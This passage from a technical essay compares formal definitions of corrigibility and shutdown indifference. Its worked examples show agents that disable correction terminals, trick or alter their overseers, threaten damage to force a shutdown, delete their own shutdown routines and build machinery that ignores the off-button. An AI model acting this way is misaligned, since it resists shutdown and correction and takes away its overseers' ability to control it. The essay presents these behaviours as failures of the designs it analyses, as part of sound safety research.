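The second row is Carey and Everitt's own test. The manipulate-invert chatbot disobeys every request, so a user who wants to be obeyed would do better with a chatbot that always shut down. In the third row, the user's values are unchanged and their requests are now accurate, but the chatbot still reverses them. It stops talking to users who value the conversation and keeps talking to those who don't. The chatbot served its original user only because it had correctly guessed how that user would respond to manipulation. Carey and Everitt construct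 a similar failure for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise the overseer's utility while learning that utility from the overseer's behaviour.

By Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10, a shutdown-aligned agent is at least weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it never ignores a request its overseer actually makes, if it meets four conditions. It must not shut down in every case, its second decision must determine whether it shuts down, it must be cautious, and it must be uncertain about the overseer's values. The last condition means roughly that, if the overseer might be requesting a shutdown or failing to be vigilant, the agent can never rule out that a shutdown would be better. It therefore has to shut down to be sure of remaining shutdown aligned. The theorem does not apply to the manipulate-invert chatbot, which can infer the user's values from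 the reversed request.

### Which changes of mind count

Carey and Everitt restate non-obstruction for the shutdown problem. Each hypothetical overseer consists of two interventions. One replaces the rule that determines U, which changes what the overseer values, and the other replaces the rule that determines H, which changes how the overseer behaves as a result. The agent is non-obstructive if, for every such pair in a stated set, the overseer does at least as well in expectation as with a shutdown, meaning E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

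This baseline differs from Turner's, which is a world where nobody activated the agent. Suppose an agent begins by replacing a town's power station with one that only it can run. The overseer's utility would have been 8 without the agent, is 5 with it, and would be −20 if the agent stopped now. The agent passes Carey and Everitt's test because 5 is more than −20, and fails Turner's because 5 is less than 8. Caution would also rule out this agent, since −20 is below 0.

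No agent that depends on its overseer's requests can pass under every possible change. The user in the last row of the chatbot table loses 1 on average with the respect-obey policy, because that user never asks for a shutdown even when one is needed. Carey and Everitt therefore restrict the set to changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that an overseer who was vigilant in a given circumstance before the change is still vigilant in it afterwards.

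Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. It partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt print the condition for non-obstruction as a strict inequality, but the theorem needs ≥, because an agent that always shuts down is obedient and ensures vigilance while doing exactly as well as a shutdown.

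One direction of the proof reuses Proposition 6. Obedience still holds when the overseer's habits change, as in the opening section, and when U changes, because U comes after S in the causal chain. Vigilance still holds by assumption. The overseer therefore still does at least as well as with a shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct an overseer whom the agent would fail. If the agent sometimes ignores requests, they imagine an overseer who makes a request in one of those situations and loses a large amount α whenever the agent ignores it. If vigilance sometimes lapses, they imagine an overseer who behaves as before but loses α whenever the agent carries on in a situation where the overseer should have stopped it. Both changes preserve vigilance, and if α is large enough, the overseer would be better off if the agent shut down.

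The theorem is this strict because the set includes overseers with arbitrarily large losses. Suppose the overseer requests a shutdown half the time, the agent's work is worth 10 when there is no request, and the agent ignores one request in a thousand. If each ignored request causes a loss of α, the overseer's average is 0.5 × 10 − 0.0005 × α, which is positive as long as α is below 10,000. If designers were confident that no ignored request could cause a loss that large, they could exclude such overseers from the set, and this agent would pass.

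The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance matters just as much. The agent that reported every plan as sound was shutdown instructable when the overseer lost 30 from a fault, so it counts as non-obstructive by Theorem 14. An overseer who loses 50 from a fault, and never presses the button because of the false reports, would do worse with this agent than with a shutdown. But that overseer is no longer vigilant, so the theorem does not apply to them. The agent is safe for overseers who respond to its uninformative reports by pressing the button every time.

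Under a different restriction, shutdown alignment might be enough for non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructable agents would then be non-obstructive too, since they are all shutdown aligned. Obeying the overseer therefore protects against a strictly larger set of changes than correctly guessing the overseer's wishes.

### Counting the ways to change the agent

These tests ask how the overseer fares. Turner also proposed a measure of how much the overseer can alter the agent itself, in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). In his model, a human and an AI agent act in turn-by-turn steps, and their actions can change not only the state of the world but also each other's policies. An agent that starts with policy π_AI in state s at time t has, by a later time n, a policy-modification corrigibility of

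max over p of I(human policy at t ; AI policy at n | s, π_AI)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the human's policy reduces our uncertainty about the agent's later policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the policies that the human could think of and carry out.

Suppose an overseer can type either "paint the walls red" or "paint the walls blue" into a terminal, and the terminal installs that policy in the agent.

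| What the agent does first | Policy-modification corrigibility |
|---|---|
| Leaves the terminal alone | 1 bit |
| Disables the terminal | 0 bits |
| Tricks the overseer into typing "blue" half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Rewires the terminal to install the opposite policy | 1 bit |

For the agent that tricks the overseer, the maximum occurs when the overseer intends to type "red" 40% of the time. The agent then ends up with the red policy 20% of the time, so there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its policy. Learning the overseer's intention reduces this by 0.32 bits, to 0.4.

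The formula conditions on the current state and the agent's current policy, but not on the overseer's real habits. Taking the maximum over p in effect sets the overseer's policy from outside, whereas an overseer's real preference for red might be evidence about other things. The formula also measures the best case, so enlarging the set of human policies cannot lower the score, but it makes the non-obstruction test harder to pass.

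As the last row of the table shows, an agent that always does the opposite of what its overseer asks is as modifiable as one that complies. This is the measure's main limitation. Turner notes that even an agent that killed the human just before adopting the requested policy could score highly. But an agent that follows every instruction under one fixed policy does not score for doing so, because its policy never changes. The opening section's agent, which stops exactly when it observes a press, would score 0 unless the press also rewrote its policy. And if an overseer could install any of 1,024 policies that differ only in trivial ways, the score would be 10 bits. Turner offers the measure to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and considers it unsafe for a capable agent to optimise.

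### Guaranteeing that the goal survives

Hudson defines corrigibility as a property of goals. The state of the world includes the goal that the agent currently holds, which an update can replace. To test a goal G, Hudson imagines a modified world in which, from certain states, such an update no longer changes the goal. Write s for the present state, a for the agent's action and s' for the next state of everything except the goal. In the modified world, starting from one of the chosen states,

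P_C(s' with G | s, a) = P(s' with G | s, a) + the probability of reaching s' with a goal changed by an update

In the modified world, the goal G is guaranteed to survive in a chosen set of states, but all other effects of the update remain. G is corrigible if, in every state where the agent holds it, the set of optimal actions is the same in the modified world as in the real one, whichever set of states is chosen.

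The intervention acts on the agent's goal after the request has arrived, so this definition neither conditions on a press nor sets the button. In the opening example, suppose that a press replaces U_N with the goal of shutting down, and that shutting down is worth 0 under U_N. The honest action is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the preventing action 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent prevents the press. If U_N were guaranteed to survive, the two actions would be worth 10 and 9, and the agent would be honest. U_N is not corrigible because the best action differs between the two cases. The corrigibility transformation passes the test because it scores every action as if the agent were going to refuse updates.

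Hudson's definition has to hold for every subset of states because a single comparison can miss an incentive. Suppose an agent must walk down one of two corridors, with a reward of 10 at the end of the left one and 9 at the end of the right. In each, there is a 50% chance of an update that would make the agent abandon its walk. The agent goes left, for an expected 5 against 4.5. If its goal were guaranteed to survive in both corridors, it would still go left, for 10 against 9. But if the goal were guaranteed to survive only in the right corridor, the agent would go right, for 9 against an expected 5. The agent would accept a smaller reward to avoid an update, but the first two cases don't reveal this because both corridors are equally safe.

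Hudson calls the definition fairly strict, since it allows for an update to any goal at any time, and suggests that a weaker one may be enough for some purposes. Whether a goal counts as corrigible depends on which update channels the designers designate. In Hudson's first gridworld, an agent with a corrigible goal is free to disable the undesignated tile. Hudson therefore warns that people must decide carefully who may send updates and which updates they may send. Adding a channel makes the requirement harder to meet, because the agent must then have no reason to avoid updates through that channel either.

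The definition does not include the overseer's utility. An agent with a corrigible goal may do serious damage before anyone can request an update, as Hudson acknowledges, and it may block an update as a side effect. If the best action under the transformed goal happens to jam the channel, it is still the best action when survival is guaranteed, so the goal still meets the definition. That agent would fail Turner's test if jamming the channel left the overseer worse off than never having activated the agent, whatever its reason.

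A corrigible goal need not let the overseer cut an action short, either. Hudson's updates take effect once the current action ends, and Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if it also gives the agent no reason to avoid being overridden partway through. Hudson proves that when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only non-consequentialist goals can be interruptible. Roughly, these goals reward the agent for its choice of action and not for the results. Interrupting an action changes its results, so an agent that cares about results has a reason to prefer actions that the overseer is less likely to interrupt. The transformed goal avoids this because it rewards the agent before the action begins.

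## When the agent gains by tying the button to bad luck

In the opening section, conditioning on the button not being pressed made a risky plan look safer because the overseer tended to stop faulty plans. An agent can also create such a correlation itself. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss worth 10 under U_N on heads and 0 on tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

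With the correction term f(a1), the agent scores each first action by E[U_N | no press; a1]. If it watches, the absence of a press is no evidence about the coin, so the score is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the score is 10. The arm raises the score without affecting the coin, because the button is pressed on tails and the correction then gives the agent the 10 it would have expected without a press.

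The theorem that this agent gives up nothing to change the chance of a press does not rule this out, because it measures what the agent gives up in E[U_N | no press], which the arm raises. Suppose building the arm lowers U_N by 4. The score is then 10 − 4 = 6, still better than 5, although the true expected value has fallen from 5 to 1. The chance of winning can be arbitrarily small. A gamble with one chance in a thousand of winning 100 is worth 0.1, but with an arm that presses after every loss, the agent values it at 100 and prefers it to a certain 50.

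The same reasoning works in reverse. If someone has already built an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, leaving it alone scores 0 and removing it scores 5, so the agent removes it and prevents a press.

### The same coin under the other constructions

Suppose the overseer presses the button so rarely, and the presses depend so little on the coin, that we can ignore them. Soares and colleagues calculate only the f(a1) row in the table below. The other figures, including the 7.5, are new calculations from the published formulas, not results from the literature. The table omits terms that are the same for both actions.

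| Construction | Credit if the coin lands tails and the arm presses | Watching | Building the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switch, shutdown pays 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| f(a1) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Nate Soares's hybrid | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Per-observation bonus, Holtman's balancing term | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal indifference | Does not enter the score | 5 | 5 |

A shutdown utility of 10 was safe in the opening example because it matched the most the agent could get under U_N. Here the agent does badly if the coin lands tails, so in that case it would prefer a shutdown worth 10. Any positive shutdown utility would give it some reason to build the arm.

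The per-observation bonus credits the agent with the most it could still get under U_N. After tails, that is 0 whether or not the button is pressed. The corrigibility transformation scores the arm as if the agent would refuse shutdown, so the agent also gets 0 on tails. Under causal indifference, do(no press) keeps the button unpressed whatever the arm does, and the coin still lands tails half the time. In all three cases, the agent is indifferent to building the arm if doing so takes away no utility, and won't build it if doing so takes away any.

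The hybrid uses do() and still fails. After a press, it gives the agent U_S plus E[U_N | do(no press)]. Because of the intervention, the expectation weights heads and tails equally and comes to 5 rather than 10. But the formula uses the expectation from before the toss. With an arm that presses on tails, the agent keeps its 10 on heads and gets 5 instead of 0 on tails, for an average of 7.5. Without the arm it averages 5, so it would give up almost 2.5 to have the arm. It would also remove an arm that presses on heads, because leaving it scores 2.5 and removing it scores 5. If the designers calculated the compensation after the coin landed, it would be 0 on tails and the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

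So it matters when the compensation is calculated and on what information, as well as whether the calculation uses do(). The same is true in Bob's case. Suppose that on his way to Tower Bridge he learns that a road is closed and he needs 60 minutes to get there, but the device still assumes 20. If someone presses the button, he walks 30 minutes to St Paul's instead and gets an extra £10, which leaves him as well off as if he had reached the bridge in 20 minutes. He therefore gains £40 from a press, and he knows this before he decides whether to distract Alice.

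The hybrid limits the damage. With the arm, it values the one-in-a-thousand gamble at about 0.2, whereas f(a1) gives 100 and the true value is 0.1.

The agent doesn't need to press the button itself or be awake when someone does. In an example from an online discussion of Armstrong's methods, an agent builds a subagent and then goes to sleep. The subagent will receive between one and ten units of material, with equal probability, and can make one paperclip from each. It can also press a button that changes the first agent's goal from paperclips to staples. If the subagent never presses the button, the first agent expects 5.5 paperclips. If the subagent presses it whenever it receives five units or fewer, the average without a press is 8 paperclips, and a correction that conditions on no press gives the first agent a value of 8 after a press as well.

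Armstrong's version avoids this by adding a chance event. Pressing the button starts a process that changes the agent's goal but has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent receives credit for what it could expect if the button were pressed and the process failed. In this example that is 3, the average of one to five, so the subagent's trick yields (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 and gains nothing. The correction still uses conditioning, but on an event that the agent cannot tie to the amount of material.

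### An asteroid and a lottery ticket

The fixed-weight rule, which gives a weight of 0.75 to the case without a press and 0.25 to the case with one, has the same weakness. In an example from Arbital, an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Suppose that a strike is worth 0 and a miss 100 under both U_N and U_S. Doing nothing scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1. The commitment scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75, because the asteroid never strikes when the button is not pressed.

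The agent behaves as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. Arbital calls the button an "outcome pump". The agent could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing if the ticket loses, and treat its chance of winning as 75%. The worst part of the asteroid case is that the agent gains nothing by deflecting the asteroid, because once it has made the commitment, its score is 75 whatever the real chance of a strike.

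Arbital distinguishes this from a failure of the plain switch, in which the agent wants the button pressed because an asteroid strike matters less under U_S than under U_N. The fixed weights prevent that failure. In the example, a strike is equally bad under both functions, but the agent still goes wrong because it treats a correlation it arranged as if it changed the odds of a strike.

The simplest form of Olah and Taylor's rule conditions on the button but uses the real probability of a press, q. The asteroid example also shows why this rule can fail to settle on any action. The agent can commit to pressing if the asteroid strikes, which makes the apparent chance of a strike q, or to pressing if it misses, which makes the apparent chance 1 − q. If q starts at 10%, the first commitment looks better, with an apparent chance of 10%. But an agent that makes it will press in 99% of cases, so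 q becomes 99%. The second commitment then looks better, with an apparent chance of 1%. But an agent that makes that one will press in only 1% of cases, so q falls to 1% and the first looks better again.

Randomising does not produce a stable policy. Such a policy would have to use the correct value of q, and with that value the weighted average chance of a strike across the two cases is the true chance, 99%. But for every q, the apparent chance of a strike under one of the two commitments is 50% or less, so one of them always beats the policy. With do() instead of conditioning, both commitments leave the chance of a strike at 99%, and the agent gains from neither.

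### Where "managing the news" comes from

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute about ordinary decisions. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, a reprint of his 1981 article), the philosopher David Lewis criticises the theory that Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, which makes no mention of causes. Lewis calls it simple and elegant but "not quite right". He argues that in some peculiar cases it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people act to receive good news about things they cannot control. He adds that many philosophers who understand the issues very well disagree with him.

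Lewis criticised what is now called evidential decision theory, and his alternative is a form of causal decision theory. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. In the version in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, a game show puts either $1,000,000 or nothing behind the first door and $10,000 behind the second. A contestant may open the first door or both. Before the contestant chooses, the producers put the million in place if their software predicts that the contestant will open only the first door, and leave the space empty if it predicts both. The software is right 51% of the time.

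Let K be what the contestant's choice cannot causally affect, here the contents of the first door. Evidential decision theory weights each possibility by Pr(K | act), so opening one door is worth 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000, and opening both is worth 0.49 × $1,010,000 + 0.51 × $10,000 = $500,000. Causal decision theory uses Pr(K), which is the same for both acts, so opening both doors is worth $10,000 more whatever that probability is.

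Some defenders of the evidential theory reply that contestants already know their own inclinations. If that knowledge contains all the evidence about the prediction, the choice adds none, and the theory also recommends both doors. Gallow answers that people do not always know themselves this well. But Gallow also thinks causal theorists go too far in ignoring all news. On Gallow's view, people should ignore news about what the world has already provided, but attend to news about how much their act would improve it.

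Soares and colleagues note that their agent's behaviour resembles what evidential decision theory prescribes. The resemblance can mislead, because the problem comes from the utility function, where f(a1) conditions on the button. A causal decision theorist who maximised that function would also value the arm at 10. An evidential decision theorist with the plain utility function U_N would not build the arm. Building it is no evidence that the coin will land heads, so causal and evidential decision theory both value it at 5. Designers therefore have to change how the button enters the calculation, since changing how the agent reasons about its own choices would not solve the problem. Gallow's exception would not justify the arm either, because the world provides the coin's result.

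### Threats after a setback, and overseers who press on good news

A coin and a tiny arm are harmless, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with no access to its button could get people to press it by committing itself to destructive acts whenever something goes wrong. Suppose a project has a 0.8 probability of success and is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent can arrange for any failure to trigger damage worth −50 under U_N, after which the overseer is certain to press the button.

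The damage occurs only if the button is pressed, so it doesn't affect E[U_N | no press]. If the damage also lowers U_S, the penalty inside f(a1) shrinks to match. The agent therefore scores the threat at 10 and the honest project at 8, however bad the damage is.

| Construction | Honest project | Project with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| f(a1) | 8 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 7.6 |
| Per-observation bonus | 8 | −2 |
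| Causal indifference, U_N term | 8 | −2 |

In the last two rows, the agent counts the damage in full because it imagines either carrying on after the failure or the button staying unpressed, and the damage happens in both cases. The hybrid agent rejects this threat, but it would make a threat whose damage was less than 40.

The agent has to make such a commitment before it knows how things will turn out. Once it has seen the project fail and recalculates, the best it can expect without a press is 0, so it no longer gains from a press. It therefore needs something that will act later, such as the arm, a subagent or a way of binding itself. This requirement gives some protection against a weak agent but very little against one that can write software.

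The reverse case undermines the button's purpose more. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 under U_N and otherwise gets 10, and it knows that its overseers would stop it after a breakthrough. Given no press, it expects 10. If it first alters the overseers so that they would not stop it, it expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Soares and colleagues warn of this incentive to modify the programmers. Elsewhere they imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and finds that drugs provide it. The discovery raises the agent's expected utility, but it is also when an overseer would most want the button to work, since a sudden windfall under a mistaken U_N may be the clearest sign of the mistake. The hybrid agent also alters the overseers, because it scores 19 if it does and 10.9 if it doesn't. With the per-observation bonus or causal indifference, both options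 score 19.

### Whether causing a shutdown is always bad

An agent that reports a fault in its own plan also makes a press more likely, and f(a1), surprisingly, rewards such reports. Under f(a1), the risky plan from the opening section scores 8 if the overseer learns nothing about faults, 9.73 with the original, imperfect inspection, and 10 if the agent reports every fault and the overseer stops exactly those plans. The per-observation bonus and causal indifference give 8 in all three cases, so the agent gains nothing by reporting. However, f(a1) only rewards reporting what U_N counts as a fault, and where U_N is wrong the agent has the opposite incentive, as the breakthrough shows.

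In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The designers block the agent's access to shutdown until it has done useful work. For example, they might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code. If the agent learns to break the code, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which removes the danger and reveals the new ability. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal like human flourishing, and that it leaves less room for excess. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain it has made them and may keep working to improve the odds, whereas an agent that has shut down can do nothing more.

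Such an agent has a strong incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson propose designing obstacles that make manipulation a poor way to get shut down. If an agent that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images in order to be turned off, its designers can shut it down, adjust the rewards and start again. They could also slow the shutdown by first cutting the agent's computing power until it could no longer scheme. Goldstein and Robinson say that defeating their proposal would require showing that no effective obstacles are possible.

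This puts too much of the burden of proof on the objector. Trial and error works when the first failure is a disturbing picture, but an agent able to do serious harm might start with that harm, and shutting it down would then come too late. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that regards every copy of itself as part of itself and tries to destroy the world to be sure that all of them stop. Their second suggestion is to use shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then give deployed systems other goals. This avoids manipulation of the public, but it gives up the tripwire in deployment, where it would matter most. On the other hand, they concede too much when they say that utility indifference avoids manipulation, because with f(a1) it does not.

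Thorstad has a narrower reason for dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests. In his version of the problem, an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe should shut down when asked and not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. He argues that a request from people is itself evidence that carrying on could end in disaster, so an agent that gives enough weight to disaster may come to prefer shutdown after receiving one, which nobody would want to forbid. Elliott Thornley, by contrast, keeps the ban on both preventing and causing a button press.

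But without the ban, Thorstad's first two conditions don't exclude an agent that threatens a catastrophe after a setback. Such an agent shuts down when asked and never prevents anyone from asking. Whether it pursues its goals "competently" is debatable. Thorstad could reply that he is asking whether people could stop a dangerous agent, and they could stop this one, but if they press the button only after the damage is done, they haven't prevented it.

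Policy-level definitions are permissive in much the same way. Because vigilance allows needless shutdown requests, the coin's arm can pass Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability, and so can a threat. Suppose that the overseer gains 10 from a successful project and loses 20 from the damage after a failure, and that the gain or loss has already happened when the overseer decides whether to press. The agent obeys the request, the overseer makes it whenever stopping is better, and a shutdown is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which is enough for caution.

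Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction does not detect the threat either, because the damage is the same whether the agent continues or shuts down. Turner's baseline is a world without the agent, so it does count the damage. An overseer who would otherwise have had 0 is worse off with the agent if they lose more than 40 from the damage, so the test forbids the threat only if the stated set includes overseers who would lose that much.

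## Whether the agent keeps its own shutdown working

The arm and the threats were ways to get the button pressed. An agent can also leave the button alone but stop responding to it, or build machines that never respond to it. The fourth desideratum rules this out by requiring that any subagents or successors also obey shutdown commands.

Programmers can rely on an agent to keep its shutdown routine only if its utility function gives it a reason to. Arbital describes an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips and whose programmers have written a shutdown routine into its code. If the agent understands the routine and can edit its own code, its search will find that deleting the routine leads to more paperclips.

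### Machinery that ignores the button

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control all the heavy machinery. The agent can design the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes some time and computing power. Suppose the project is worth 9 under U_N if the software has this feature and 10 if it doesn't. After a press, U_S gives 0 for a safe halt and −100 if the machines carry on.

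| Machinery | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f(a1) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 10 |

The agent builds the defiant machinery because the total is 10 if it does and 9 if it doesn't. When the agent expects −100 from a shutdown, the penalty part of f(a1) adds 100, which cancels the loss. If the loss were a million, f(a1) would be 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10.

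Let v_S(a1) = E[U_S | press; a1], the counterpart of v_N. Theorem 6 states the general result that if one action is better than another by ε under v_N and worse by δ under v_S, the agent chooses the first, however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent ranks first actions by v_N alone. The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code. An emergency brake that works only after a press adds nothing to v_N, so the agent would devote no resources to maintaining it.

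The plain switch, which has no correction term, does better on this point. Its agent prefers obedient machinery whenever the chance of a press is above 1/101, or about 1%. But the agent also values a press at 0 and no press at 9, so it has a reason to lower that chance, and below 1/101 it too builds the defiant machinery. The correction term removes the reason to prevent a press, but it also removes U_S from the agent's choice of first action.

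### Recalculating the offset

Armstrong's offset θ, the gap between the best the agent can expect under U_N and under U_S, has the same problem. Over many steps, the agent can value a future button press using the θ it has now or the θ it will have then. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argue that both choices fail.

Suppose the agent's prospects are 10 under U_N and 2 under U_S, so θ is 8. It holds a lottery ticket, and if the ticket wins, its prospects under U_N will rise to 50 and θ will rise to 48. Using its present θ, the agent values a press after a win at 2 + 8 = 10, compared with 50 for no press, so it would want its later self to give up as much as 40 to prevent the press. The later self, with θ at 48, gets 50 whether or not the press happens, so it gives up nothing to prevent it. The agent's plans are inconsistent over time, and if it can edit itself, it has a reason to stop θ from changing.

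If the agent instead uses the θ it will have at the time, its plans are consistent, but it no longer cares whether it shuts down properly. Suppose it could delete its shutdown routine to free a little memory. A press would then be worth −100 under U_S instead of 2, but θ would rise from 8 to 110, so the agent would still expect 10 after a press. It would therefore delete the routine to free the memory.

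### Adding the value of shutdown instead of subtracting it

An agent can be indifferent to whether the button is pressed and still care how well a shutdown goes. One reader of the paper by Soares and colleagues suggested adding the expected value of shutdown, E[U_S | press; a1], to the agent's utility when there is no press, instead of subtracting it after a press. In simplified form, the agent receives U_N + E[U_S | press; a1] without a press and U_S + E[U_N | no press; a1] after one. With defiant machinery it expects −90 in both cases, and with obedient machinery it expects 9 in both. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, but it builds the obedient machinery because it expects more utility that way.

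This version still conditions on the button, so the agent can gain from the coin-and-arm trick. Causal indifference avoids that trick and also gives obedient machinery the higher score, 9 + 0 = 9 against 10 − 100 = −90 for disobedient machinery. The agent accepts the inconvenience even if the overseer almost never presses the button.

The fixed weight on U_S, rather than the intervention, protects the shutdown. The fixed-weight rule with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 uses conditioning instead of intervention and makes the same choice. The per-observation bonus passes the coin test but fails here, because it credits the agent only with the most it could still get under U_N. The table applies each published formula to the machinery example.

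| Construction | Obedient machinery | Defiant machinery |
|---|---|---|
| f(a1) | 9 | 10 |
| Per-observation bonus, Holtman's balancing term | 9 | 10 |
| Corrigibility transformation, without its bonus | 9 | 10 |
| Per-observation version with a fixed shutdown weight p = 0.1 | 8.1 | −1 |
| Fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25, with conditioning | 6.75 | −17.5 |
| Causal indifference, equal weights | 9 | −90 |

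Bob's walk to Tower Bridge shows the effect of the weight p. Suppose he sets out an hour before midnight, and Alice can press the button only ten minutes after he leaves. The direct route takes 20 minutes and earns him £40, but ten minutes in, he is 30 minutes from St Paul's. Another route takes 21 minutes and earns him £39, but at that point he is only 15 minutes from St Paul's. Under his original contract, the direct route is worth £40 whether or not Alice presses the button, so he takes it.

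Suppose the contract gives the cathedral a fixed weight of 0.1. If St Paul's also pays £1 for every minute left before midnight, a press would leave him with £20 on the direct route and £35 on the other. The direct route scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 and the other scores 0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 35 = 38.6, so he gives up the extra minute. He does this for any weight above 1/16, and he still has no reason to interfere with Alice.

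### Two propositions about obedience

Carey and Everitt state conditions under which each kind of indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent. In both cases, U_S is −k if the agent or any subagent keeps running after a press, and 0 if they all stop. They state that, under these conditions, some value of k is large enough for this result.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
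|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every policy whose first action is best for U_N given no press ensures it | The optimal policy ensures it once k is large enough |
| Ability to obey | Every such first action leaves the agent some way to obey | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of a press | Every policy leaves both a press and no press possible | No assumption |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | The optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough |
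| Result | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

The machinery example violates the second condition of Proposition 16. The best first action for U_N is to build the defiant machinery, and no later decision can stop that machinery. Proposition 17 requires only that the agent could have built obedient machinery, and the penalty k makes the agent build it.

In the proof of Proposition 17, a disobedient policy that keeps running with probability r under do(press) loses k × r. Its advantage under U_N is limited, so it scores below an obedient policy once k exceeds that advantage divided by r. In the example, the advantage is 1 and r is 1, so any k above 1 is enough. If the defiant software failed to stop only once in a thousand presses, k would have to be above 1,000. The model has finitely many policies, so one large enough k works for all of them.

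The two results also differ for requests the agent never expected. Suppose the overseer sometimes presses the button on weekdays but never on Sundays. A utility-indifferent agent that chooses its whole plan in advance, by averaging over what will really happen, gives no weight to a Sunday press. Ignoring one scores as well as obeying it, so the agent counts as weakly shutdown instructable either way. Under do(press), the button is pressed on Sundays too, and a plan that ignored Sunday presses would lose k/7. A causally indifferent agent therefore plans to obey every day of the week.

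The gap is narrower in the original model of Soares and colleagues, where the agent chooses its final action after seeing whether the button was pressed. If it was, Theorem 3 implies that the agent maximises U_S, however unlikely it thought a press was. This helps only if the agent can still stop everything it has built.

The algorithm for utility indifference in Carey and Everitt's preprint appears to contain a misprint. Its last line gives the agent R^N plus the correction after the button is pressed, where R^N and R^S are the paper's names for U_N and U_S. The lines that calculate the correction and the agent's second decision use R^S instead, as does the proof. Implemented as written, the last line would give the agent no reason to shut down.

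Both propositions assume vigilance instead of deriving it from the agent's objective, so they show that the agent will do what the overseer asks if the overseer asks at the right times.

### Agents that create other agents

The corrigibility transformation scores each action as though the agent would refuse updates, so by itself it also favours the machinery that resists shutdown. Hudson extends it to *secondary agents*, meaning every agent descended from the first, including successors and the agents they create. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and only gives an incentive to create agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

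The extension makes two changes:

- The agent gains the ability to refuse updates on behalf of all its secondary agents as well as itself.
- The designers subtract a penalty δ_P from the value of any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. The penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values that any actions have under the original goal.

The designers then apply the ordinary transformation, with its bonus for accepting updates, to this penalised goal.

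Letting the agent refuse shutdown on behalf of secondary agents keeps it from avoiding them altogether. Suppose it could do the construction work itself for a value of 6. If it builds obedient machinery and the overseer shuts the machines down half the time, it expects 4.5, so it would rather work alone. If it can also refuse shutdown for the machines, building them has an expected value of 9, so it builds them. The bonus then leads the agent to accept shutdown requests even though it could refuse them.

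The penalty deters the agent from building defiant machinery. If the available actions range in value from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 gives defiant machinery a score of −1. Hudson's Theorem 3.6 states that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update. However, the theorem measures performance by the penalised goal. By the original U_N, the agent still gives up 1 to build machinery that obeys.

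The theorem also assumes that the designers know which actions create agents without recursively corrigible goals. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as an approximation. That would miss ordinary control software for a crane. Because machinery that defies shutdown is still worth more under the original goal, the agent has a reason to look for ways to build it that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues raise the same objection to penalties for deception, and it applies here until someone can define the forbidden actions by their effects. None of Hudson's three experiments lets an agent create another, so they don't test the extension.

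### How much a working shutdown should cost

A fixed weight on U_S makes the agent give up some value under U_N to keep its shutdown working, but only up to a limit. With equal weights and a loss of 100 under U_S for defiant machinery, the agent still builds it if the gain under U_N is more than 100. A reader of the original paper objected that the decisions with the most at stake under U_N are also the most dangerous. The reader's example was an agent that decides it must take over the world to save it, starts building an army of subagents, and judges that making them obey the button is not worth the added risk of failure.

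Raising the weight creates the opposite problem. Suppose defiance loses 1,000,000 under U_S, and one more round of testing would lower the chance of a failed shutdown by one in 100,000. The test is then worth 10 to the agent, as much as the whole construction project. Soares and colleagues warn against requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown "at all costs" because it could spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still stop. Proposition 17 avoids the problem by assuming that some policy obeys with probability 1, but real machinery always has some chance of failing, so a very large k would keep the agent testing.

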